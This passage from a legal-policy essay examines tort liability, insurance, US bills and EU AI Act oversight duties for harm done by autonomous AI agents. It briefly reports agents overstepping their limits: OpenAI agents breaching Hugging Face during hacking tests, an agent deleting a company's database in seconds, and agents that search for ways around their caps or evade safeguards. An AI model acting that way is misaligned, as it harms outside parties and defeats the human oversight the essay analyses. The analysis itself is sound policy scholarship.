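The taskforce is most helpful to claimants on causation. If the defendant failed to keep records, a court can draw inferences or treat the claimant's evidence more generously. Experts can run simulations with different safeguards to see whether the harm would probably still have occurred. Where proof is impossible in principle, the taskforce points to *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), in which workers had developed cancer after several employers exposed them to asbestos. Scientists could not establish whose asbestos was responsible,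 but the House of Lords held that it was enough that each employer had materially increased the risk. The same approach would help someone injured by an agent whose behaviour no expert can explain, but courts have not applied it outside personal injury, so it would be of little use to a company like Hugging Face.

### The reasonable robot

Some scholars think the law should judge people against machines. In *The Reasonable Robot*, Ryan Abbott argues that once AI is safer than people and can practically replace them, "AI should set the baseline for the new standard of care" (quoted in Ramakrishnan). A driver could then be negligent for causing an accident that a self-driving car would have avoided, even if she drove as well as any human could.

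Ramakrishnan asks which machines would set the baseline. A court could compare an agent with others built on similar models, given the same computing power, or doing the same job. If another firm had added software that lets the model use tools, the court would also have to decide whether to judge the model alone or the combination. He sees no principled way to choose. Choosing a baseline is easier for driving, where systems do much the same job and people can count crashes, than for an agent that does whatever its user asks.

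The taskforce accepts part of Abbott's idea. It says that a radiologist might be negligent for failing to use an AI system that would have detected a cancer. It also says that professionals should sufficiently understand the AI they use, and that failing to oversee its output is likely to be negligent. If a system outperforms radiologists but none of them can follow its reasoning, these requirements conflict. A court could reconcile them by treating knowledge of the system's track record as sufficient understanding. The radiologist would need to know how often it errs and with which patients, but would not have to explain how it reads a scan.

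### When reasonable care is not enough

In October 2026, Hawthorne asked in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework for harm by rogue agents if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk. The answer depends largely on what the framework is meant to do. Negligence gives companies a reason to take worthwhile precautions, but victims bear the cost of accidents that happen despite them.

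That cost can be large. On the high estimate in the monitoring example, a careful firm pays $2 million a year for monitoring and still leaves outsiders with a 5% chance of a $50 million loss, or $2.5 million a year on average. On the low estimate, the firm can reasonably do without monitoring, and outsiders bear an average loss of $2 million a year. They have no claim in either case. Drivers accept a similar bargain with one another, but they all create risks and benefit from driving, whereas a company that has never used an AI agent may still lose its data to someone else's agent.

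Ramakrishnan's reforms would leave victims to bear most of this loss. Under his wider duty, developers would still be liable only if they were careless, and under the milder version of his malfunction rule, a careful developer could still avoid liability by persuading the jury that it had done everything it reasonably could.

English law already makes an exception for some victims. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the final version of the taskforce's statement says more than the draft about "non-delegable" duties, which an organisation cannot discharge by entrusting the work to someone else. A hospital owes such a duty to its patients, so an NHS trust could be liable for a fault in another company's diagnostic tool even if the trust had taken every reasonable step to keep patients safe. The trust could then seek a contribution from the tool's developer. But the exception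 depends on a relationship like that between hospital and patient, which a company running an AI agent does not have with a stranger whose servers the agent breaks into.

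## Strict liability, insurance and harms too large to pay for

Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless, so a court would not have to decide which estimate was right in the monitoring example. Under the high estimate, the careful firm would have to cover the $2.5 million a year that outsiders lose on average. It would still pay for monitoring, because spending $2 million would save it $7.5 million in damages. Under the low estimate, it would skip monitoring and compensate its victims instead.

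Strict liability seems to avoid the problem of human oversight because a claimant needs to show only that the system caused the harm and that the defendant is legally responsible for it, without naming a precaution that the defendant should have taken. The firm also has to consider whether the system is worth running. If agents that nobody can monitor bring in $6 million and cause $10 million of harm each year, a firm that pays for the harm has good reason to switch them off.

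### Abnormally dangerous activities

US courts reserve strict liability for a few situations, of which "abnormally dangerous activities" are the most promising for AI. The idea goes back to *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which a mill owner had to pay after water from his new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, although he had not been careless. English judges have confined that rule to dangerous things that escape from land, while American judges developed a broader category that includes blasting. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil groups the development of frontier AI (the most capable models) with dynamite and pet tigers.

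The American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Torts lists six factors for a judge to weigh:

1. Whether the activity creates a high degree of risk to people, land or goods. Training a model on a company's own computers injures nobody by itself. Running hundreds of hacking agents with their filters off is a better candidate.
2. Whether the harm is likely to be great. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon could kill thousands, and the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that the law has always treated such risks as abnormally dangerous. Most AI accidents are far smaller.
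3. Whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk. No developer knows how to build an agent that reliably keeps to its limits. Chris Painter, METR's president, told a Senate hearing that agents' speed and volume often make detailed human supervision impossible, as Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*.
4. Whether the activity is uncommon. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, but a great many people use them.
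5. Whether the activity suits the place. This makes sense for blasting beside houses. A data centre's address matters much less, though a judge might ask whether hacking agents belonged on a network with a route to the internet.
6. Whether the danger outweighs the activity's value to the community. The answer would differ between a medical model and one that mostly writes malware.

The factor about reasonable care can hurt a claimant who has a good negligence case. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to impose strict liability on the company that shipped it, because careful handling could have prevented the leak and negligence law was therefore adequate. OpenAI could make a similar argument, since it says its monitors would have caught the Hugging Face attack in time. That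 defence would be embarrassing, but it might defeat a strict liability claim. A developer whose agents got past every known safeguard could not use it, so strict liability fits cases where supervision was impossible better than cases where the developer neglected it.

The later Restatement (Third) reduces the test to two requirements. The activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Ramakrishnan expects the common-usage requirement to become harder to meet as more developers, including foreign ones, build models with dangerous capabilities. Claimants may not succeed by arguing that few companies train such models, because the Restatement's commentary treats gas mains and power lines as common even though very few companies operate them. They count as common because they run through the whole community,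 and chatbots are beginning to be similarly widespread.

Courts also distinguish between using a dangerous thing and selling it. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), the Oregon Supreme Court declined to hold a gun maker strictly liable because the danger came from misuse of the gun. A developer that sells access to a model resembles the gun maker, while one that runs its own agents is closer to the blasting contractor. The doctrine might therefore help claimants most in cases about internal tests, which US product liability does not cover. They would still be asking judges to extend it a long way, from explosives to software.

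### Weil's case and Ramakrishnan's objections

In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes and disputes, Weil argues that courts deciding negligence claims examine the precautions taken, not the decision to do something dangerous. Weil says negligence "has no purchase" when a harmful behaviour emerges that current science can't predict or prevent, because there is no precaution to examine.

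Ramakrishnan replies that a court can treat the release itself as careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also says he has found no case in which an AI developer argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to foresee or prevent. Developers instead say they took reasonable precautions, probably because a jury would react badly to the other argument.

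*Lance* shows that Weil's gap is smaller than he says, but the gap still covers many of the systems that worry him, because "too harmful for anyone" is a demanding standard. A model that helps millions of people and occasionally does something terrible would not meet it.

They also disagree about proof of causation. Weil prefers strict liability partly because the claimant has to show only that the model caused the injury, not that more testing would have prevented it. Ramakrishnan points out that judges often relax the rules on causation once they have seen clear evidence of carelessness. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman died of a rare lung disease after a naval hospital had prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug, and the court allowed the inference that the overdose caused the disease. Ramakrishnan speculates that judges who hear no evidence of carelessness might dismiss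 more claims for lack of proof. Weil's argument is stronger when the model plainly caused the harm, as when logs show an agent deleting a database. When it is unclear whether a chatbot contributed to a suicide, evidence of carelessness may help the family get the case to a jury.

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that developers would pay for the harm their models do to others but would not be paid for all the benefits. Suppose a model that finds security holes earns its developer $5 million a year, saves outsiders $30 million, and helps criminals do $10 million of damage. Society gains $25 million, but a developer that had to pay for all the damage would withdraw the model. Weil answers that governments should subsidise useful AI. Ramakrishnan doubts that this would help, because a general subsidy does not change the developer's reasons for restricting a particular capability. For example,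 a developer liable for overdoses would still have reason to make its model refuse questions about safe doses, however large the subsidy.

Strict liability for misuse would also reach some innocent conduct. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a pupil learns to steal from cryptocurrency wallets. No court would hold the developer liable just for the teaching. Supporters can limit the rule to abnormally dangerous capabilities, but they must then say which ones qualify. Attacking a power grid autonomously presumably would, finding flaws in sophisticated code might, and finding them in simple code probably would not. Ramakrishnan says that courts could draw these lines only by asking how much risk each capability creates and what justifies it, the same questions they already ask in negligence cases. The Future of Life Institute's model bill suggests a way around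 this by making developers strictly liable when they cause catastrophic harm, which a legislature can define by the number of deaths or the dollar losses. Developers could still be strictly liable for innocent conduct that led to a large disaster, but not for the thefts in Ramakrishnan's example.

The last of these objections is that strict liability could produce less information about models and their developers. Claimants who have to prove carelessness will demand internal emails and test results, and may publish what they find, but under strict liability they have less need of these documents. Ramakrishnan thinks this loss is probably modest, because lawyers would still look for misconduct to win larger damages. He is more worried that developers will avoid learning about their own models. Test results can help a victim prove that a model caused harm. Under negligence they can also help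 the developer prove that it was careful, but care is no defence under strict liability. Strict liability could even tempt a developer to publish a model's weights, since victims would then struggle to show whose model a criminal had used.

### When the harm is bigger than the firm

Strict liability gives a firm the right incentives only if it can pay. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion runs a 0.1% risk each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year:

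0.1% × $1 trillion = $1 billion

But the developer can't lose more than it has, so its expected payment is only $10 million:

0.1% × $10 billion = $10 million

A firm that bears only 1% of the risk it creates leaves the other 99% to its potential victims. Economists call such a firm "judgment-proof". It would refuse to spend $50 million a year on a safeguard that halved the risk and spared other people an expected $500 million, because its own expected payment would fall by just $5 million.

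According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), one large provider's contract terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The clause doesn't stop an injured third party from suing the provider, but it may leave a customer with far less money to pay in the end.

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better than strict liability in these conditions, because a firm can avoid bankruptcy by being careful. He imagines a developer that has $5 billion in assets, could cause $200 billion in damage, and can choose among three safety regimes. The costs and risks in this table are his, and the other columns are calculated from them.

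| Safety regime | Cost | Risk of catastrophe | Expected harm | Cost plus expected damages under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2bn | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1bn | $75m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $200m | $205m |

Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic regime because it costs the least overall. Under negligence, the developer would choose the advanced regime if a jury would accept it as reasonable care, because the developer could then spend $50 million and owe no damages. This difference supports Ramakrishnan's point.

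The comprehensive regime would be by far the best for everyone else, but on Ramakrishnan's own figures negligence gives the developer too weak an incentive to adopt it, though he calls the incentive significant. If juries insisted on the comprehensive regime, the developer could spend $200 million to avoid liability or keep the basic regime at a total expected cost of $60 million, so a purely self-interested developer would keep the basic one. Negligence improves incentives near insolvency, but it can't deter a firm with the threat of losses beyond its assets.

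### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes making firms pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) describes his proposal as letting people sue AI companies over "nearly catastrophic" disasters. If an accident showed that a developer had been running a much larger risk, the court would add punitive damages to reflect the harm that no court could make it pay for later. American courts normally award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, for malice or reckless indifference. Weil would use them to correct the developer's incentives.

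Suppose the $10 billion developer also has a 2% chance each year of a smaller incident that does $100 million of damage. To make it bear the whole risk of catastrophe, courts would have to load the missing $990 million a year onto those incidents:

$990 million ÷ 2% = $49.5 billion

Each incident would therefore cost the developer $49.5 billion in punitive damages, which is 495 times the compensation and almost five times what the company is worth. After paying the compensation, the company could pay at most $9.9 billion of this. That is an expected $198 million a year, only a fifth of the missing amount.

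The US Constitution would stop a court long before that. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court struck down a $2 million punitive award to a doctor whose new car BMW had secretly repainted. The award was 500 times his $4,000 loss. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would satisfy due process. At 9 to 1, the developer would pay $900 million in punitive damages for each incident, or an expected $18 million a year, which is less than 2% of the missing amount. Punitive damages at that ratio would recover all of it only if incidents of this size happened slightly more than once a year.

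Weil's supporters can cite one precedent, *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld a punitive award 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's fraudulent scheme could have done far more damage if it had succeeded. A near miss could also have done far more damage. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury can't use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, and that would include most victims of a trillion-dollar catastrophe.

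*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) raises the constitutional problem and adds two practical ones. Small harms that reliably indicate a larger risk may be hard to find, and punitive awards give developers a very noisy signal about what to fix. The Hugging Face breach shows both problems. It may have been a near miss for an attack on a hospital or a bank, or something peculiar to agents trying to understand a scoring program. A jury would have to decide which it was, then estimate the harm from a catastrophe that has never happened.

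### Insurance and the nuclear model

Legislators could instead require developers to insure themselves, as most drivers must. If the $10 billion developer had to carry $100 billion of cover, its insurer would expect to pay out $100 million a year and would charge at least that much. The developer would then pay for 10% of the risk instead of 1%. If the insurer offered a lower premium for better safeguards, the developer would also have a reason to install them.

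In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) recommend compulsory insurance for some uses of AI and strict liability for some harms, and would reserve punitive damages for catastrophes that nobody can insure. They acknowledge that AI is difficult to insure. Insurers rely on customers having accidents at different times, so that premiums from the majority who don't claim pay for the losses of those who do. But thousands of businesses may depend on one developer's model, and a single flaw in it could lead all of them to claim in the same week. Insurers also need data on past losses to calculate premiums, and there is very little for a new model.

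Many insurers have responded by excluding AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, a company that drafts standard policy wordings for US insurers, has offered them clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for some of its professional and directors' policies. But in 2025, some underwriters at Lloyd's of London began selling cover, through a start-up called Armilla, for claims that arise when an AI tool performs worse than it did when first assessed. They don't have to understand the model to do this, only measure its errors. This approach suits a customer service chatbot much better than an agent that may one day do something nobody has measured.

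Several writers use nuclear power as a model for handling the largest risks. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators must buy private insurance, currently about $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors each contribute up to a fixed amount, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Beyond that, the operators owe nothing, and Congress has to decide how to help the victims. Because every operator could have to pay for another's accident, each has a reason to care how the others run their plants. After Three Mile Island, the industry set up an institute to inspect the plants.

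*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a similar regime for AI developers, whose liability for catastrophes would be strict, exclusive and capped. Exclusive liability means victims can claim only against the developer, which reduces litigation and lets insurers commit more money to each risk. The cap keeps premiums affordable. According to the paper, raising the cap a great deal would probably improve safety little, because spending to prevent very rare disasters doesn't increase much in response to larger penalties.

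The cap helps victims of a medium-sized disaster, who could count on being paid. It does much less to improve the developer's incentives. A fund of $16 billion would cover 1.6% of a trillion-dollar catastrophe, and a pool of a few AI companies might not raise even that. Exclusive liability would also shield a deployer that had recklessly given an agent control of a power station, unless the developer could recover the money from the deployer.

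Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, thinks liability only weakly deters extreme risks because managers tend to avoid thinking about them. He suggests collective insurance, like the nuclear industry's, as a possible long-term answer once people understand the risks better.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers according to the risk they create. In the example, the annual fee would be the missing $990 million. This avoids both the constitutional limit and the wait for a near miss. But the government would have to know that the risk was 0.1%. If its experts put it at 0.01%, the fee would be $99 million, and nobody could tell from accident records which figure was right. Under strict liability a court doesn't have to estimate the risk, but an insurer or an official still does when the harm is too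 large to pay for.

### The Senate proposals of autumn 2026

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. Krishnan describes Hawley as pushing for strict developer liability, and he told a hearing the day before that AI companies should answer for faulty products like any other manufacturer. The bill itself is milder. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would do the following:

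- Apply parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to operators that knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking.
- Make developers liable, in both civil and criminal law, if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.
- Let the US Attorney General and state attorneys general sue to stop operators and developers from committing or attempting hacking offences.

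The bill would remove the main obstacle to a hacking case against OpenAI, the need to prove intentional access. OpenAI knew that its agents could hack, since it was measuring how well they did it. The case would then depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable, which is a negligence question. A developer that took every reasonable precaution with an uncontrollable agent would have a defence, so the bill would leave the gap that strict liability is meant to fill.

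The rule for operators raises a different difficulty, because an agent can't be reckless in any sense that criminal law currently recognises. A court would probably have to look for recklessness in the people who ran it. Hawley seems to want that. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes him as wanting to make users liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way".

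Senators were also negotiating a broader bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, the override might displace statutes such as California's AB 316, so victims could benefit from a federal duty of care but lose some of the help that states now give them.

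None of this is law. In mid-November, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still listed the Hawley-Murphy bill as a proposal, along with the CLAIM Act, a House bill that would also let people sue over hacking by AI agents. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them 56 of the 100 Senate seats. President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, and overriding a veto would take 67 Senate votes if every senator voted.

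## Regulatory duties that require human oversight

Damages and insurance do little to deter a developer from risking a catastrophe that it could never pay for. Legislators therefore also make rules that apply before any harm occurs, and some require firms to keep a person in charge of their AI systems. That requirement is hard to meet when nobody can follow what the system does.

Regulatory duties differ in how much they depend on human oversight. Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to decide several thousand personal loan applications a day. A regulator could require a result (the bank must treat every applicant fairly), a procedure (it must test the agent, keep records and appoint someone to oversee it) or care (it must take reasonable steps to find and reduce the risks).

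### Results, procedures and care

Of the regimes that Reed and colleagues compare, data protection law and UK financial regulation mainly require results, so in theory it doesn't matter why a firm failed. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data must follow the rules and be able to prove that it did. If the bank's agent starts consulting applicants' social media accounts, the bank can't blame the agent, because letting the agent choose which data to use was itself a decision about how to use personal data. The Dutch data protection authority took the same view when it rejected the Dutch tax authority's defence that nobody there had personally decided to discriminate against the parents the tax authority wrongly accused of fraud.

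Regulators enforce duties to achieve a result less strictly than the wording suggests, so human oversight may still matter even where such a duty seems to make it irrelevant. Reed and colleagues give two reasons. First, regulators publish guidance, and their enforcement policies often state or imply that a firm that followed it will only have to put things right for the future. Second, regulators expect firms to meet their duties through internal controls, which can reduce a risk but not remove it, so a heavy penalty for an isolated failure is hard to justify. In practice, the duty becomes something like "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but falls short of a guarantee.

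Reed and colleagues base this on enforcement policies rather than a count of cases, but a 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice supports the same conclusion. Hackers had stolen data about millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency. The court held that the theft did not by itself prove that the agency's security was inadequate, but that the agency had to prove it was adequate. The bank might struggle to prove the same for an agent that its staff don't understand. It also couldn't rely on having followed the UK data regulator's guidance on AI, which in July 2026 still covered only systems older than generative AI.

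The rules for online platforms, chiefly the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act, mostly require platforms to take care, by looking for risks from illegal and harmful content and taking proportionate steps against them. Unpredictable systems weaken this type of duty most, because a platform can't take steps against a risk it hasn't identified. It may also be unclear whether the duty applies. If a company tells an agent to promote its business, and the agent gets the platform's own AI to write the posts, it is hard to say whether a user created them. In February 2026, Ofcom, which enforces the UK Act, said it could investigate whether X had dealt with the risk of users seeing illegal AI-generated images on its platform, but not the creation of such images by the standalone Grok service.

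The EU AI Act mostly prescribes procedures, so an inspector can check compliance without judging whether an AI agent behaves well. If a bank uses an agent, for example, the inspector can check that the bank tested it, completed the required documents and reported incidents. An agent's autonomy does little to stop a firm from complying with these rules, but it makes compliance less likely to prevent harm, because the procedures help only if legislators correctly predicted what could go wrong.

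### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The Act's main rule on human oversight, Article 14, applies to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Others are intended for listed uses in eight sensitive areas, including education, employment and the administration of justice. Assessing people's creditworthiness is one of the listed uses, so Article 14 covers the bank's agent.

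Article 14 binds the developer, which must design the system so that people can oversee it "effectively" while it is in use. The developer can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The overseers must be able to do the following, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice malfunctions and unexpected behaviour.
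- Stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.
- Interpret the output correctly.
- Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene, or use a stop button or similar procedure to bring the system to a halt in a safe state.

Article 26 requires the deployer, in this case the bank, to follow the developer's instructions, choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, use suitable input data, monitor the system and keep its logs. If the bank has reason to think using the agent as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend the agent and notify the developer and the authorities.

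Reed and colleagues class most of these as duties of care but describe the duty to suspend as absolute. "Absolute" is slightly too strong, because the Act takes its definition of risk from EU product safety law, and that definition covers only danger beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. The bank doesn't have to suspend an agent that makes occasional mistakes. But if the bank has reason to think that the agent is rejecting people because of their ethnicity, it can't leave the agent running while it looks for the cause.

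This duty works even when nobody can explain the agent's behaviour, but somebody has to notice that behaviour. Reed and colleagues point out that a firm that barely monitors its systems can plausibly claim ignorance, while thorough monitoring triggers duties to act. A negligent bank would still breach its duty to monitor, but a regulator would first have to discover the breach.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the two articles leave a gap because developers must design for oversight and tell deployers what to do, but deployers don't have to do it. The gap seems smaller than that, since the instructions must describe the oversight measures and deployers must follow the instructions. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources "for the purpose of implementing" those measures, which suggests that implementing them is mandatory.

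### Which duties apply now

Neither article binds anyone yet. In June 2026 the European Parliament and the Council approved amendments that postponed the duties for high-risk systems, largely because the technical standards that explain how to comply were late. The main dates are now as follows:

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
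| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for systems used in the eight sensitive areas | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Until December 2027, anyone who objects to the bank's agent will have to rely on data protection, equality and financial law. Even after that, the Act will generally not cover a high-risk system that was already on the market unless its design changes significantly.

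The duties on general-purpose models matter because most agents run on such models. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply, and 24 developers had signed it by mid-2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Under the code, developers of the most capable models must assess four risks, including loss of control. But according to Gardhouse and colleagues, the code gives little concrete guidance on reducing the risk of loss of control and doesn't cover measures such as emergency stops.

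Article 14 would probably not have covered the Hugging Face breach even if it had been in force. Testing a model's hacking skills is not one of the Act's high-risk uses, and the Act exempts most testing done before a system goes on the market.

### Why agents fit the Act badly

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes systems with clear boundaries and fairly stable risks. Whether a system is high-risk depends partly on what its developer intends it for, and a general-purpose agent may be intended for almost anything. In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines that would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk unless the developer explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the instructions showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. This should stop a developer from avoiding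 high-risk status by disclaiming lending uses for an agent that is plainly useful for lending.

The requirement to understand a system's capacities and limits is also harder to meet for agents, because they can be good at one task and bad at a closely related one. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment in which its Claude model ran an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock to suit employees' tastes, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver products in person. With a newer model and better oversight tools, the system did much better at Anthropic's offices. The same system then lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation 5. An overseer who had watched it only at Anthropic would have misjudged its limits.

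Their most serious objection is that Article 14 assumes people can follow the system in real time and stop it or undo what it has done. Someone must specify in advance what triggers an automatic shutdown. Undoing an action requires a safe earlier state, which may not exist. A stop button would have been little use to PocketOS, whose database disappeared in about nine seconds. The objection is weaker for the bank's agent, because the bank could hold each payment for a day and cancel the bad loans. How much the objection matters therefore depends on what the deployer allows the agent to do without a delay.

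Gardhouse and colleagues also think the Act does too little about the gaps in knowledge along the supply chain. The firm that builds the agent has to explain its output and limitations, but the Act doesn't require the developer of the underlying model to disclose enough detail. Better disclosure would help where the model's developer understands the problem, but not where nobody does.

### Whether human overseers notice errors

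Article 14 also assumes that a competent person with the right information will notice when a system is wrong. In 2022, Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms and found little evidence for this assumption. He argued that such policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) repeats his criticism and argues that the phrase "human in the loop" reassures people without specifying what the human does.

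Some experimental evidence supports Green's view. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggested ratings that they were led to believe came from an AI system. In 12 of the 40 main cases, the researchers deliberately suggested a wrong rating. The most experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%. All of them were qualified and could see the whole image, so meeting Article 26's competence requirement would not have solved the problem.

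The World Economic Forum's opinion piece *The oversight paradox* cites older flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55% of the time when an automated system misled them or missed a problem. The pilots had the information they needed to catch the system's mistakes. The article adds that overseers lose their skills as machines take over the work. A lawyer who spends two years checking contracts drafted by AI, for example, may lose the ability to notice a missing clause. This is plausible, though the article doesn't measure how quickly skills decline.

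Wilson and colleagues summarise the broadest evidence, Vaccaro and colleagues' review of more than a hundred experiments. On average, people working with AI performed worse than the better of the two working alone. Adding a person reduced performance on tasks where the AI was better than people and improved it on other tasks. If that pattern holds for the bank, staff who review the agent's loan decisions might make them worse on average once the agent becomes better than they are.

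But an overseer may be worth employing even if she lowers average accuracy. She might wrongly reverse ten sound loans but also stop the agent from emptying an account. The experiments also mostly involved people judging a machine's suggestions one at a time. They give good reason to doubt that the bank's employees could check thousands of decisions a day, but much weaker evidence about whether a well-equipped team could stop an agent that was plainly out of control.

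### A duty to oversee what nobody can oversee

Suppose the bank's agent acts too fast for staff to follow, and for reasons they can't understand. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) examines more than 40 regulatory documents and concludes that requiring human control conflicts with the autonomy of AI systems. Lawyers could resolve this conflict by treating the agent as unlawful, by accepting nominal human review, or by interpreting the duty of human oversight as a duty to limit what the agent can do.

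Article 14's wording partly supports the view that the agent is unlawful. A developer can't lawfully put a high-risk system on the market unless people can oversee it effectively. But the article also says that oversight measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context, so the drafters evidently expected some fairly autonomous systems to pass. If effective oversight meant understanding each decision as it happened, the Act would prohibit many of the credit-scoring models that banks already use. The drafters classed credit scoring as high-risk, which subjects it to conditions, rather than banning it.

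On the most lenient view, the bank would need only a trained employee with a screen and a stop button. Firms also have reason to favour this view because human involvement can exempt a decision from other rules. For example, Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions with significant effects only if they are based "solely" on automated processing, so a firm may hope to avoid it by having someone approve whatever the system recommends.

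The legal texts give very little support to the view that nominal human review is enough. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective oversight and mentions automation bias. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, regulators insist that the reviewer must have the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to judge it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing an automated score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the test is whether there was "meaningful human involvement". Nominal review may still be common, but only because regulators seldom observe how reviewers work.

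The bank might still be able to comply by limiting what the agent may do. Article 14 allows this, since it lets the developer build oversight measures into the system. For example, the bank could cap the size of each loan, block the agent's access to irrelevant data and delay payments. It could also have employees decide a sample of applications without seeing the agent's answers, which would avoid some of the automation bias. The overseers would monitor approval rates and totals, and stop the agent if these moved outside an expected range.

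Reed and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about data protection, arguing that a firm can't rely on policies for reviewing an agent's decisions and must use technical means to restrict what the agent can do. They cite two cases to show that regulators have already decided this, but both are poor support. The UK regulator closed its investigation into Snap's chatbot after Snap improved its risk assessment, and Hamburg's regulator fined the clothing retailer H&M because managers had kept notes on employees' private lives. The GDPR's requirement to build data protection into a system's design is a better basis for the argument.

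US financial regulators already use this approach for trading that is too fast for people to watch. In 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule that requires brokers with direct access to a stock exchange to have automated controls that block orders above preset limits. In August 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent out millions of orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC charged Knight with having inadequate controls, not with failing to have staff review each order, and Knight paid $12 million to settle.

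The legal texts therefore best support the view that developers can comply by limiting what an agent can do, provided the limits work. An agent that searches for ways around its limits is much harder to reconcile with Article 14. If the developer can't show that the loan agent will respect its caps and stop when told to, people can't oversee it effectively even from a distance, and the developer shouldn't be able to sell it for lending. The same agent could still write the bank's advertisements, because the Act doesn't class that as high-risk. The duty would keep some uncontrollable agents out of high-risk uses without banning them altogether.

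Legislators can also decide that a system doesn't need a human overseer. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to set safety principles under which authorised self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This replaces human oversight with a required level of safety. Like Abbott's proposed standard of care, this approach suits driving better than general-purpose agents.

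### The response of financial regulators

Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, examined how AI could change retail financial services for the board of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct in the UK. He received 140 written submissions and found that no firm wanted to change the basic rule that senior managers are personally accountable. He divides the use of AI into five levels according to what the human does, and assesses how well the Senior Managers Regime works at each:

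| Level | Human's role | Does the regime work? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator, who uses AI as a tool | Yes |
| 2 | Collaborator, who works with it | Yes |
| 3 | Consultant: AI recommends and the human decides | Yes, if the human can challenge the AI effectively |
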